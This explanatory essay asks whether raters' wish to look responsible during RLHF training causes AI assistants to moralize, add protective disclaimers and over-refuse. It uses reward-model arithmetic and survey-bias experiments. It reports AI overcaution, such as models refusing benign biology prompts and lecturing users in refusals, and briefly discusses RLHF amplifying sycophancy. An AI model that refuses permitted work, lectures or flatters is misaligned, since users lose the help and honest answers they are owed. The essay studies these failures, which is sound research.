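# Rater self-presentation as a cause of moralizing and hedging in AI assistants

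## The claim, the behaviour it explains and its rivals

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies train to answer requests from the public. As part of that training, companies recruit people, usually for pay, to compare or score an assistant's answers, then adjust the model to produce more of the kind of answer these raters chose. Assistants trained this way have often lectured users, added needless warnings and refused harmless requests. One explanation is that this happened partly because raters chose answers that made the raters themselves look responsible, and training then made such answers more common.

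A user might ask an assistant whether to buy shares in a company called Acme. A plain answer would be that they probably shouldn't with money they will need soon, because a single company's shares can lose most of their value, and that a fund holding the whole market spreads the risk. A more guarded assistant replies that it is not a licensed adviser and cannot recommend particular shares, and suggests a professional. A lecturing assistant replies that betting on one company is irresponsible and that the user ought to think of their dependants. The request comes from *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow their developers' behaviour rules. The rules quoted there include a similar guarded reply as the bad example. The good example also declines to give direct financial advice, but offers help with the decision and mentions index funds.

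The lecture is a case of moralizing, which means unrequested moral judgment or instruction directed at the user. An assistant that discusses the ethics of investing with a user who asked about ethics is using moral vocabulary but not moralizing. *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes moralizing from moral vocabulary in German debates, newspapers and online discussions. It counts a passage as moralizing if the passage invokes a moral value to back a demand, but not if it only reports on a subject such as child poverty. Two annotators who applied this test agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

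A protective disclaimer is a warning or referral that guards against blame without telling the user how likely the answer is to be true. An example is "I am not a licensed adviser", which would be just as accurate before bad advice as before good advice. An epistemic hedge signals that the assistant is unsure whether its answer is true. For example, "Acme may cut its dividend, but my figures are a year old" tells the user what to check. Developers have reason to keep hedges like this, so counting them together with disclaimers will be misleading.

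An evasive answer avoids the request without saying why, for example by giving a paragraph on how every investor has different goals. Over-refusal means declining a request that the assistant could have answered safely. A single reply often does several of these things at once.

### From a rater's choice to an assistant's habit

The usual name for this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe its three standard stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on requests paired with good answers. Raters then see a request with two candidate answers and choose one, and the record of each choice is a preference label. From many such labels the developers train a reward model, a second model that takes a request and an answer and returns a score, *r*. The usual formula turns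 a difference in scores into a predicted choice:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts an even split. If answer A leads by one point, it predicts that raters will prefer A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. In the last stage, the assistant answers new requests and the reward model scores the answers. An algorithm then shifts the assistant towards the kind of answer that scores well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned starting point.

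Raters don't have to see any of the answers in that last stage, because the reward model scores the answers in their place. It contains no record of the raters' reasons. If raters prefer replies with a disclaimer to otherwise similar replies in enough comparisons, a disclaimer raises the score, and the assistant may start adding one to answers about tax or cooking that no rater ever judged.

All this assumes that a label is evidence of what the rater prefers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that it often is not, because people asked about unfamiliar or value-laden matters give answers without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot. When they dropped the least consistent annotators from existing rating data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Their argument leaves room for the self-presentation claim but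 does not directly support it, since a rater who always picks the respectable answer would easily pass a consistency test.

More raters would not necessarily help. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that independent errors in both directions average out, but a lean in one direction remains however many labels a company collects. They are writing about stress and distress among raters, which they offer as a hypothesis to test. A bias from raters' shared wish to look responsible would also remain after averaging. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists risk aversion, self-enhancement and acquiescence among the human biases that could influence raters' judgments.

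### What the claim says

Self-presentation means choosing an answer partly for how it makes one look, to others or to oneself. It is one source of what survey researchers call social desirability bias, where people's reports differ from what they privately think or do in the direction of social approval. Applied to raters, the claim is that some who chose the cautious answer would have chosen differently had they believed that nobody, themselves included, would judge them by the choice.

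The words "themselves included" make the claim harder to test, because anonymity removes only the outside audience. A rater whose labels nobody can trace may still like to think of herself as someone who would warn a stranger about Acme. An experiment comparing named raters with anonymous ones would miss that part of the effect.

The counterfactual must also hold pay and instructions fixed. Otherwise, imagining that nobody would judge the raters also removes their worry that a reviewer might reject their work, and an effect of money would be wrongly attributed to self-presentation.

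The claim is that self-presentation partly causes the behaviour. Suppose, with invented figures, that raters choose the cautious Acme answer in 60 of 100 comparisons and would choose it in 52 if they expected no judgment from anyone. Self-presentation then accounts for eight of the 60 choices. However, the reward model learns from how far the choices depart from an even split, and without self-presentation that departure would shrink from ten choices to two. The raters could therefore be mostly sincere even if self-presentation accounts for most of their effect on the model.

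The shares of moralizing and hedging attributed to different causes don't have to add up to 100%, because the same behaviour may depend on more than one cause. For example, instructions to be cautious may give raters who want to look responsible an opportunity to favour more caution than the instructions require. Removing either the instructions or the wish to look responsible would then remove the same lectures. The claim could also be true of raters but explain little about assistants, if later training overrode the effect of the raters' labels.

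### Rival explanations

The most obvious rival explanation is that raters were simply following their guidelines, the written instructions on which answers to prefer. Futurism describes one such document from the data-labelling company Surge AI, last updated in July 2024, with sections on medical advice, hate speech and violence. But developers' published rules now discourage moralizing, at least in places. OpenAI (2025) asks for a "non-moralizing, non-lecturing manner" even with users drawn to extremism, and Anthropic calls some forms of paternalism and moralizing disrespectful.

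Raters may also have sincerely thought the careful answer better, in which case changing the audience would not change their choice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a cautious answer may please people in safety-critical domains and annoy them in casual conversation, so sincere caution should vary with the subject. A similar explanation is concern for an imagined stranger. The rater did not ask about Acme and has no money at stake, but can picture a reader in debt who would put the rent money into it. The rater would then choose the same label as under self-presentation, but to protect that reader rather than the rater's own reputation.

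Money is another possible motive. Fortune (2023) reported complaints from six Google contract workers who checked a chatbot's answers on matters such as medication doses and state laws, with deadlines as short as three minutes. One described colleagues as "scared, stressed, underpaid". A worker in that position has reason to choose the answer that no reviewer could fault, regardless of her own opinion of it and even if she cares little what others think of her.

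Other rival explanations do not involve the raters' motives. Refusal training, which uses examples or rewards to teach a model to decline harmful requests, can generalize too far, so that the model refuses a question about how to kill a computer process as if it were about killing someone. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) treats refusals as a reflection of company policy. An AI judge, a language model that labels or scores responses in place of a human rater, could pass on a preference for caution that no person expressed during that training. The text on which a model first trains, before any feedback, also contains many warnings and sermons. *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024), which examines how models praise users for their plans, presumes that this habit comes mostly from feedback and other late training.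 It adds that the earlier text probably conditions the habit, and treats the question as empirical and still open.

### How common the behaviour is in models of 2025 and 2026

Some of the behaviour the claim was meant to explain has become less common. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) reports that disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of language models' answers to 500 medical questions in 2022 and in 0.97% in 2025. Disclaimers can be useful, and Sharma and colleagues regard their decline as a danger to patients.

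Refusals of everyday requests are uncommon too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates between 2.3% and 4.3% for three models with downloadable weights, tested on 100,000 prompts from real conversations. A few of those prompts may have deserved a refusal, so the rate of over-refusal may be even lower.

Results are very different in particular fields. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested several models on biological research questions. On its twelve benign prompts, each tried five times, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% of the entire prompt set. Raters at every company presumably like to look responsible, so differences in refusal training or company policy explain such a wide gap between developers on a single subject more easily than that motive does.

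What a model writes when it refuses is separate from how often it refuses. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, analysed the rhetoric of chatbot refusals and found that they begin apologetically and then escalate, advising users about what is "important" and "not appropriate". Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, quantified the pattern by sending 200 harmful prompts to 16 models (counting a model's reasoning mode separately). The replies were sorted in three steps: whether the model complied, what reason it gave if it did not, and how it worded the refusal. GPT-5.5 did the sorting, after two of the researchers had coded 100 replies by hand as a check.

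The models declined in 77% of cases. Of those refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason (harm, illegality or the wrongness of the act), 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's own rules and 1% said the model was unable to help. Li and colleagues also measured "negative stance", which is closer to moralizing than giving an ethical reason is, because the reply explicitly presents the request or the intent behind it as wrong, beyond naming a forbidden category. Thirteen of the 16 models did this in 55–91% of their refusals. The same thirteen made a "normative suggestion", recommending some other course as morally better, in 25–61%, although the AI judge matched the human coders less closely on that feature. Even in replies about suicide and self-harm, negative stance appeared in around 40% of refusals.

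These prompts were harmful, and some deserved condemnation, so the figures do not measure moralizing at people with innocent questions. Their trend over time is still relevant to the rater explanation. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, took a negative stance in 4% of its refusals and gave no reason in 92% of them. The share with a negative stance rose to 55% for GPT-5 and 61% for GPT-5.3. Raters' wish to look responsible is unlikely to have grown fifteenfold in two years. Either the training changed in some other way, or raters began to see longer, reasoned refusals and rewarded them. Anthropic's models followed a different path, with Claude Opus 3 already strongly judgmental in early 2024. At both companies, apologies fell from over 90% of refusals in models of early 2024 to 4% or less by early 2026, so the apologetic opening that Zappavigna describes no longer fits the newest models compared.

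Li and colleagues interpret the pattern using the sociological concept of "face", the public self-image that people protect in conversation. A refusal on moral grounds protects the speaker's image at the listener's expense. A rater concerned with her own image might pick such a refusal, but that doesn't prove that raters picked them for this reason.

None of the 16 models softened a refusal with a hedge such as "I don't think I can do this". Assistants do hedge when they give personal advice. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, van Nuenen (2026) gave four low-cost models 11,565 posts from a Reddit relationships forum and used word and phrase counts to compare their advice with the highest-voted qualifying comment on each post.

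| Measure | Top Reddit comments | Four models |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty ratio (higher means more confident wording, fewer hedges) | 0.42 | 0.15–0.28 |
| Leave ratio (higher means more advice to leave) | 0.58 | 0.20–0.40 |
| Therapy vocabulary per 1,000 tokens | 2.4 | 4.7–11.0 |
| Leave ratio on the 153 posts where commenters most agreed | 0.87 | 0.34–0.57 |

The gap between the models and the commenters was wider on the clear cases, many of which involved abuse or discovered infidelity, whereas honest uncertainty would predict a narrower one. The gap also remained when the models identified the harm. On 891 posts that all four classified as harmful situations, their leave ratio was 0.39, against 0.64 for the commenters. When van Nuenen told the models to answer as a commenter on the forum would, the gap in hedging shrank by 48% and the gap in advice to leave by 38%. A substantial part of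 the caution is therefore a default that an instruction can change. Van Nuenen concludes that the study's design cannot show whether that default comes from alignment training, training data or model architecture.

The Reddit baseline is also skewed. Voters on the forum reward blunt verdicts, so its top comments are more directive than the advice most people would get from a friend. The commenters may also be presenting themselves as much as any rater does, because they are scored in public by an audience that admires decisiveness.

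## How a wish to look responsible could pass from a label into a model

### What a preference label adds up

The formula that turns a reward model's scores into predicted choices also serves as a model of the rater. Suppose she compares two answers, A and B. Let *v* be how much better she privately thinks A is, with a negative *v* if she prefers B. The standard model of her choice is:

P(A over B) = σ(v), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

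This is the earlier formula with *v* in place of the difference in scores. Self-presentation adds a second term:

P(A over B) = σ(v + λs)

Here *s* is how much more responsible the rater would look by choosing A instead of B, and λ is how much she cares about looking responsible. If A is the lecture about buying Acme shares and B is the plain answer, *s* is positive under the self-presentation claim. If she doesn't care about looking responsible, λ is zero and the formula reduces to the standard one.

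The rival motives enter in the same way:

P(A over B) = σ(v + λs + γg + αh + μm)

The new quantities are how much better A fits the guidelines (*g*), how much more it protects an imagined stranger (*h*) and how much more it protects the rater from a reviewer who might reject her work (*m*). The Greek letters are the weights she gives them. Sincere caution has no separate term because a rater who honestly thinks the careful answer is better already has a higher *v*.

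But her choices depend only on the sum, so a company that collected 10,000 labels on the Acme pair could estimate the sum very precisely without learning its parts. If raters choose the lecture 57% of the time, the sum is about 0.3. They may mildly like the lecture (*v* = 0.3), or mildly dislike it (*v* = −0.4) and want to look responsible (*λs* = 0.7). Or they may dislike it just as much but be following guidelines that contribute the same 0.7. All three groups would produce the same labels, and therefore the same reward model and assistant.

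Bénabou and Tirole's economics paper *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006) models why people give blood, vote or donate to charity. In the model, a person acts from an intrinsic motive, a material motive and a concern for reputation. An observer who sees only the act learns only the combined strength of the three.

More sophisticated analysis of the same choices does not show whether raters made them to look responsible. Comparing thousands of pairs with and without a disclaimer would measure the total effect of disclaimers on raters' choices, whatever its cause. A consistency test would not help either, since a rater who always chooses the respectable answer passes it.

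Lectures could spread even if no rater liked them. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model whose better answers to certain prompts tended to contain the word "AI" and whose worse answers did not. GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. Between answers with similar content, it preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time, yet training on its rankings raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to about 100%. People who labelled the same kind of data produced a similar bias toward the word. Hahm and colleagues created the link between quality and keyword on purpose, so their result shows only that this can happen. But if an early assistant's best-informed answers about money also tended to include a lecture, raters who disliked lectures could have trained it to give more of them.

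### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that raters privately find the lecture slightly worse than the plain answer (*v* = −0.4), that choosing it makes them look more responsible (*λs* = 0.7), and that the other terms are zero. If appearances did not matter, they would choose the lecture with probability σ(−0.4), or 40%. In their recorded labels, they choose it with probability σ(0.3), or 57%.

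Companies sometimes give the same pair to several raters and keep the majority verdict. With three independent raters, the lecture wins if all three choose it or exactly two do:

0.574³ + 3 × 0.574² × 0.426 ≈ 0.61

The majority therefore picks the lecture 61% of the time, more often than a single rater does. If the raters had followed their private views, the lecture would have won 35% of the time.

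A reward model that fits the individual labels perfectly gives the lecture a lead of 0.3 points. In the ideal case, the last stage of training then produces:

π ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β)

In this formula, π₀ is how likely an answer was before this stage, π is how likely it is afterwards, and *r* is its score. β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting point, so a small β lets the assistant drift far.

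Suppose the assistant lectured in 10% of its replies at the start, so the odds of a lecture were 1 to 9. With β = 0.1, a lead of 0.3 points multiplies those odds by e³, or about 20. The new odds are 20 to 9, so the assistant lectures in 69% of its replies. With the private values, the lecture would have trailed by 0.4 points, which would have multiplied the original odds by e⁻⁴, or about 0.018, and nearly eliminated lectures.

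| | Private values only | With the wish to look responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Reward lead of the lecture | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| One rater chooses the lecture | 40% | 57% |
| Majority of three chooses it | 35% | 61% |
| Assistant lectures after training (from 10%) | 0.2% | 69% |

Changing 17 choices in 100 is therefore enough to make the assistant lecture most of the time instead of almost never, but much of this effect comes from the assumptions. With a penalty ten times as strong (β = 1), the final shares would be 13% and 7%, a difference few users would notice. With the original penalty, if the assistant had started out lecturing in only one reply in 1,000, the same reward lead would raise that to about 2%.

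The example also assumes that every rater wants to look responsible. If only half the labels came from such raters, raters overall would prefer the lecture in 49% of comparisons, and training would reduce lectures from 10% to about 6%. Self-presentation would then preserve some lectures that training would otherwise have removed. Lectures would become more common only if these raters supplied nearly six in ten labels.

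### How training enlarges a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general version of this arithmetic for a different fault. Sycophancy, in their sense, is agreeing with a user's false belief. They prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when answers with that behaviour carry more of the exponential weight, exp(r/β) in the notation above, than answers without it. They also trace the difference in scores back to the raters. When the reward model can fit the raters' choices exactly, sycophantic answers score higher on average if and only if the log-odds of raters choosing them over corrections are positive on average. (Log-odds are the number inside σ.)

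That condition differs from winning most comparisons. Suppose ten equally common lectures are each compared with the same plain answer. Nine win 57% of the time, and the tenth is so offensive that it wins only 2%. Lectures then win 52% of all comparisons, but their average score is below the plain answer's because the tenth loses so heavily. Very light training would make lectures rarer. Stronger training would make them more common, since the assistant could drop the offensive lecture and keep the other nine. Counting how often raters chose lectures therefore isn't enough to tell whether training made lectures more or less common.

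Shapira and colleagues then looked for such score differences in public reward models. They added a user's mistaken belief to each of many factual questions, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They next had a model produce several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more frequent on the prompts where agreeing answers scored higher on average, and less frequent on the others.

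This is good evidence that a biased score can lead to a biased assistant, but not that raters favour lectures. If anything, the bias that Shapira and colleagues studied would work against lectures, since they suggest that raters may prefer answers that feel supportive and spare the user embarrassment. The proofs also assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimization, which real training lacks, so the 69% in the example is best read as the end point of an ideal process.

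### Why more labels do not remove it

The worked example can quantify the difference that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe between random errors and a shared bias. Suppose the raters have no wish to look responsible, but a fifth of their labels are coin tosses because they are tired or bored. The lecture then wins 42% of comparisons instead of 40%, and its score trails by 0.32 instead of 0.4. The coin tosses move the lecture's win rate closer to 50% but can't raise it above 50%, so training still reduces lectures, to about 0.5% of replies.

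A shared wish to look responsible can bias the labels because it moves every rater in the same direction. In the worked example, 57% is the true rate at which these raters choose the lecture on record, and a larger sample only measures that rate more accurately. With 100 labels, the sampling error is about five percentage points, so the lecture's lead over an even split might still be due to chance. With 10,000 labels, the error is half a point, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. More data would therefore train the reward model more reliably toward a preference that the raters do not privately hold.

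If the company trains the reward model only on the majority verdicts of three raters, the lecture's lead grows from 0.3 to 0.45 points, and the final share of lectures rises from 69% to 91%. Majority voting helps guard against careless raters, but it also strengthens any tendency most raters share.

### The objection that nobody is watching

All of this requires λ*s* to be above zero. The main objection is that it isn't, because raters have no audience to impress. They typically work alone, through a contractor's platform, and no user will ever find out who preferred the lecture about Acme.

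A rater could want to look responsible to at least three audiences: the client that ordered the labels, the reviewer who checks their quality, and herself. The reviewer is the most obvious audience but the least useful for the argument, because a rater who behaves differently under review may only be protecting her income. The same problem arises with the client if it can drop her from the project. A convincing reply to the objection has to show that people care how they look even when no one can reward or punish them.

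Jordan and Rand's *Signaling when no one is watching* (2019) provides some of that evidence. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. In their game, one player received 30 cents and could split it with a stranger. Participants rated their outrage at a player who kept everything. Some participants also had the chance to share money with someone else. Sharing shows good character more directly than condemning a selfish person does, so condemnation improves a person's reputation less if they also had the chance to share. That chance should not affect participants' outrage in an anonymous game, where nobody's reputation is at stake.

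Participants who could only condemn the selfish player reported outrage of 35.2 on a scale from 0 to 100, against 30.2 for those who could also share. In further experiments, participants could pay 5 cents to take 15 cents from the selfish player. Of those with no chance to share, 32% did so, against 27% of the others. Jordan and Rand conclude that people carry a habit of protecting their reputation into situations where it is not at stake. Another possible explanation is that participants who had just kept their own money were more lenient toward someone who did the same, but Jordan and Rand report some evidence that this does not fully explain the difference.

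The effect on paid punishment appeared only among participants who did worse on tests of comprehension and careful reasoning. The effect on outrage, which was free to express, also appeared among those who did better. Choosing the lecture is usually free for a rater too, so the outrage result is probably the closer comparison. Jordan and Rand also asked 2,924 participants afterwards whose opinion of them they had cared about. On a scale from 1 to 7, concern with looking good to themselves averaged 3.38, to others 2.87, and to whoever had posted the task 2.74. The three answers were strongly correlated, so we cannot tell from them which audience produced the effect, but they give no reason to exclude a rater's wish to look good to herself.

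Bénabou and Tirole argue that people have reason to impress themselves because they may forget their own motives. People remember what they did better than why they did it, and later judge what sort of person they are from their actions. A rater who chooses the responsible answer can therefore later take that choice as evidence that she is responsible. In their model this self-signalling has the same mathematics as signalling to other people, so λ*s* can stand for either audience. *Identity, morals, and taboos* (2011) builds a wider theory of moral behaviour on the same premise, that people infer their own values from their past choices.

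The experimental evidence is more mixed than the theory. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) reviews it, including studies in which people roll a die in private and receive money according to the number they report. Across 90 such experiments, participants gave up an average of 38% of the most they could have earned, although nobody could have caught them lying. The review also covers a reason to expect self-signalling in labelling work, which is that looking good is easier when a choice has little effect. In one experiment, people said they would pay more to protect endangered animals when the question was hypothetical than when real money was at stake, while their offers for a restaurant voucher did not differ significantly. A single preference label has almost no effect, so a rater can be high-minded without giving anything up.

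However, Bénabou and Henkel also describe a test that failed. Participants divided money with another person, knowing that their decision was either certain to take effect or had only a one-in-three chance. Generosity cost less on average in the second case, but the increase in giving was too small to distinguish from chance.

The reply to the objection is weak for several reasons. None of these experiments involved rating an assistant's answers. Someone who divides money once may remember it as evidence of her character, but a rater on her three-hundredth comparison of the day will probably not remember Acme. A habit of behaving as if observed might also fade over months in which nobody comments on a label. The direction of the effect is also an assumption. A rater who admires plain speaking, or wants to seem respectful of other adults, would look better to herself by rejecting the lecture,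 which would make *s* negative.

An effect too small to notice in any one rater could still matter after training, so the small size of the effects is a less serious weakness than it seems. The five-point difference in paid punishment corresponds to a shift of about 0.27 inside σ. If a shift of that size favoured lectures in preference labels, then with β = 0.1 it would multiply the odds of a lecture by about 15. Nobody has shown such a shift in raters' labels.

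### What each explanation predicts

Raters' choices show only the combined effect of several influences, so learning about one influence requires changing it and seeing whether the choices change. Removing the existing advice on caution is more informative than telling raters to mark lectures down. That instruction would reduce lectures under almost every explanation, since even a sincere moralizer may follow an order, so it would not reveal why raters chose lectures before.

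Changing pay is harder, because payment can affect how a choice looks to others. Bénabou and Tirole cite a study of 238 people invited to become blood donors. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, 30% agreed when offered about $7, and 53% agreed when they could pass the money to a cancer charity. Men showed no significant change. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that payment spoils the good impression, because a donor who accepts it might be donating for the money. A bonus for cautious labels could similarly strengthen the financial motive and weaken the wish to look responsible, so the combined effect would be hard to interpret. Guaranteeing raters' pay whatever a reviewer thinks of their labels avoids most of that problem.

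By the same reasoning, written guidelines could either increase or reduce self-presentation. Without them, raters know less about what a reviewer admires, but a rater who chooses caution unprompted gives better evidence of good character.

Anonymity alone would not distinguish a rater who wants to think well of herself from one who worries about a stranger. Both would still choose the lecture in private, and both would have less reason to choose it if they were going to use the answer themselves. Their choices should differ when they know that nobody will ever receive the answer or learn from it. A rater then has no stranger to worry about, but she can still choose the lecture to feel responsible, and she gives up nothing by doing so.

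For each explanation, the table gives the predicted change in lectures by an assistant trained on the labels if only that explanation were true. "Other causes" covers refusal training, AI judges, the text the model was first trained on, and lectures that merely accompany better answers.

| Explanation | Nobody can trace the labels | Guidelines drop their advice on caution | Pay no longer depends on review | The rater will use the answer herself | Nobody will receive the answer |
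|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking responsible to others | Fewer | Either direction | No change | Probably fewer | No change |
| Looking responsible to oneself | No change | Either direction | No change | Probably fewer | No change or more |
| Following guidelines | No change | Fewer | No change | No change | No change |
| Concern for a stranger | No change | No change | No change | Fewer | Fewer |
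| Fear of rejected work | Fewer | Fewer, if reviewers stop enforcing it | Fewer | No change | No change |
| Sincere preference for caution | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Other causes | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change |

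## Experiments on whether being watched changes what people say and judge

Survey researchers have long tested how people's answers change when nobody can trace the answers back to them. Most of the questions are about the respondent's own conduct, such as taking drugs or failing to vote, so the results do not transfer directly to a rater comparing two replies about Acme shares. But they indicate roughly how large such effects usually are, and sometimes which audience produces them.

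### Impressing others and deceiving oneself

In *Determinants of social desirability bias in sensitive surveys*, Krumpal (2011) reviews the psychologist Delroy Paulhus's distinction between two reasons people give the approved answer. In impression management, people choose the answer they expect others to approve of. In self-deception, they answer mainly to protect their own favourable view of themselves. A rater engaged in impression management wants to look responsible to others, while one engaged in self-deception wants to see herself as responsible.

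Privacy should affect these two motives differently. Krumpal describes a rational-choice account in which bias requires a strong desire for approval, some doubt about privacy, and a belief that observers would react differently to different answers. On this account, complete privacy removes the bias. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, instead require that the respondent have an audience in mind and believe that this audience can work out her answer, that it prefers a particular answer, and that giving a different one would have bad consequences for her. They count the respondent herself as a possible audience, and a promise of confidentiality cannot hide her answer from herself.

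Raters meet the condition that someone can work out their answers, because the labelling platform records every choice. It is less clear whether they know which answers the audience prefers. A survey respondent can be fairly sure that an interviewer approves of voting, but a rater may have no idea whether the client wants more or fewer lectures about shares.

### Answering alone or to an interviewer

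The simplest test randomly assigns people to answer the same questions either to an interviewer or alone, on paper or a screen. Tourangeau and Yan (2007), in *Sensitive questions in surveys*, conclude that misreporting is common and depends largely on the situation, because people edit their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer or trouble with third parties. They compared seven experiments on illegal drug use. According to Qualtrics' *How to Ask Sensitive Survey Questions* (2018), the median relative increase in reported use was 30% when people answered alone. If 10% of people admitted drug use to an interviewer, for example, 13% would admit it in private.

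The size of the effect varies with the topic. *Asking Sensitive Questions in Surveys* (Yan, 2016) lists the ratio of private to interviewer-led reports in several studies. It was 1.08 for having smoked at least 100 cigarettes, 1.16 for having a criminal conviction, 1.81 for having used cocaine and 1.93 for the number of sexual partners. Two studies of marijuana use gave 1.26 and 1.48.

When survey methods produce different rates of unflattering answers, researchers usually assume that the higher rate is more accurate. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, point out that most such comparisons have no records to check the answers against. They surveyed recent university graduates, whose records they could consult, and found that those who answered online reported more unflattering facts, and reported more accurately, than those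 who spoke to a telephone interviewer.

Raters already work alone at a screen, so the difference between people's answers in interviews and in private questionnaires indicates how much bias raters' working conditions may already have removed. It is little help in predicting the effect of more anonymity.

### Hiding the answer in a count

A list experiment lets people admit to something without the interviewer knowing who did. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group reads a list of harmless statements and reports only how many are true of them. The other group does the same with a sensitive statement added to the list. Unless someone in the second group reports that none or all of the statements apply, the interviewer cannot tell whether the sensitive one does. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people to whom the sensitive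 statement applies.

Blair and colleagues illustrate the method with a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election. The harmless list had four items, such as seeing campaign posters nearby or meeting a politician. One group's list also included receiving money from a party or politician, and another group's included voting for a party or politician because of such money. From the published counts, the average was 1.73 items for the harmless list, 1.93 with the item about receiving money and 1.96 with the item about being influenced by it. The estimates are therefore:

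1.93 − 1.73 = 0.20, so about 20% received money

1.96 − 1.73 = 0.23, so about 23% voted as they did because of money

The second figure should not exceed the first, since nobody can be influenced by money they never received. But each estimate has a margin of error of about ten points, so the difference between them is not meaningful. When interviewers asked directly, the share of people who admitted receiving money was about the same as the list estimate, but the share who admitted that it had influenced their vote was clearly lower than the list estimate. Kenyans in this survey were apparently willing to say that a politician had paid them but reluctant to say that the payment had worked.

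Blair and colleagues then looked for every list experiment conducted up to the end of 2017. They analysed 264 that had both list and direct estimates and for which researchers had predicted a bias. The table gives the direct estimate minus the list estimate, so a positive number means people overreported when asked directly and a negative number means they underreported.

| Topic | Predicted sign | Average gap, in percentage points | 95% interval | Experiments |
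|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | + | +14 | 7 to 21 | 21 |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | − | −8 | −16 to 0 | 13 |
| Vote buying | − | −8 | −13 to −4 | 19 |
| Voting | + | +7 | −1 to 14 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | − | +4 | −2 to 9 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | − | −1 | −7 to 4 | 12 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | − | −1 | −8 to 6 | 16 |
| All topics where people might claim too much | + | +12 | 8 to 15 | 68 |
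| All topics where people might admit too little | − | −4 | −5 to −2 | 196 |

A later correction, *Errata*, changes ten numbers in the article's text but confirms those in its table, which are the ones used here.

The largest gap is in questions about authoritarian regimes, where the wrong answer could lead to prison. Fear of punishment resembles a rater's fear of having work rejected more than a wish to look responsible. Questions about prejudice come closer to testing self-presentation alone, since a respondent who admits prejudice risks little except disapproval. The average gap on those questions is close to zero. This surprised Blair and colleagues, who suggest that people may really hold the views they report, or that the list may not hide their answers well enough for them to be honest.

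List experiments are also imprecise. In a typical survey of 2,000 people, the standard error is about 4.1 points for a list experiment and 1.1 for a direct question, so a list experiment would need about 28,000 people to match the direct question's precision. Blair and colleagues therefore say that their results rule out average biases of 10 or 15 points on most topics, but not smaller ones. A five-point shift in raters' choices could considerably change an assistant after training, and most of these experiments would have missed an effect of that size.

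List experiments also do not hide a respondent's answer from herself. Someone who will not admit even to herself that money influenced her vote will leave that item out of her count. The method can therefore measure impression management but not self-deception, so the results on prejudice do not rule out a bias that people maintain for their own benefit.

### Telling people that someone will check

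The bogus pipeline is a method that convinces people a false answer will be found out. In the classic version, researchers attach respondents to a machine that supposedly detects lies. In one such experiment, respondents generally admitted more sensitive behaviour but claimed less exercise, so they were not simply saying yes to everything.

American election officials keep public records of who voted, so researchers who study voting don't need a fake machine. *Experiments to Reduce the Over-Reporting of Voting* (Hanmer, Banks and White, 2014) surveyed 2,517 US citizens online after the 2010 midterm elections and later compared their answers with those records. A third of the sample saw a standard question about whether they had voted. Another third also read that the researchers would check official records, and the rest read only that some people who say they voted did not.

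Among the 1,028 people with no record of voting, 24.8% claimed to have voted when they were asked the standard question. The warning about records reduced that to 17.2%. The milder remark reduced it to about 20%, but that drop could easily be due to chance.

About a quarter of nonvoters said they had voted, even though no interviewer was present. Hanmer and colleagues argue that many people think of themselves as voters and answer that way even after missing an election. On this account, the warning works because people would find it worse to see themselves as liars than as nonvoters. But the warning could also embarrass them in front of the researchers or prompt them to search their memories more carefully, so the experiment does not separate self-deception from the other causes.

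Blair and colleagues favour faulty memory as the explanation for false claims of voting. Their list experiments on voting show only a small and uncertain gap, so they conclude that sensitivity explains at most a small part of these claims. But a nonvoter who wants to think of herself as a voter would also count voting as true on a list. The two sets of results are therefore compatible with a substantial role for self-image, the part of the self-presentation claim that making answers anonymous cannot test.

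### Telling people what the researcher wants

A rater may also try to give the client what it seems to want, whether or not that makes her look responsible. Psychologists call this tendency a demand effect when it occurs in experiments. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) measured it by giving some participants the impression that the researchers hoped for a high response and others that they hoped for a low one, in eleven standard tasks with around 19,000 participants. The two groups' responses differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, which is about 6.5 percentage points for a choice that would otherwise split evenly.

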